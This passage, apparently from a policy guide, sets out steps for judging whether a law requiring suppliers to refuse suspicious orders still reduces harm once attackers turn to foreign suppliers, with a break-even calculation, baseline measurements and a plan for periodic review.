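4. **Run the break-even test.** Suppose three quarters of refused attackers try a foreign supplier and half of those get what they ordered. Then 37.5 percent of the blocked harm returns. Even if everybody else turns to a different kind of attack, the law still helps as long as that attack has a lower expected harm than the original.
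5. **Add deterrence, delay and arrests, without counting anyone twice.** Reports of suspicious orders should reduce *d* only to the extent that someone has the staff to investigate them.
6. **Choose the measurements before the law takes effect.** Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Managing Displacement* recommends building the analysis of displacement into a project from the start. Useful baselines would be coverage, the results of test orders and the number of customers who try again after a refusal, with separate figures for foreign suppliers where possible.
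7. **Compare the alternatives and set a date for review.** Officials should ask what the same money would achieve if they spent it on detection or vaccines, and repeat the exercise when the technology changes enough to alter the estimates.
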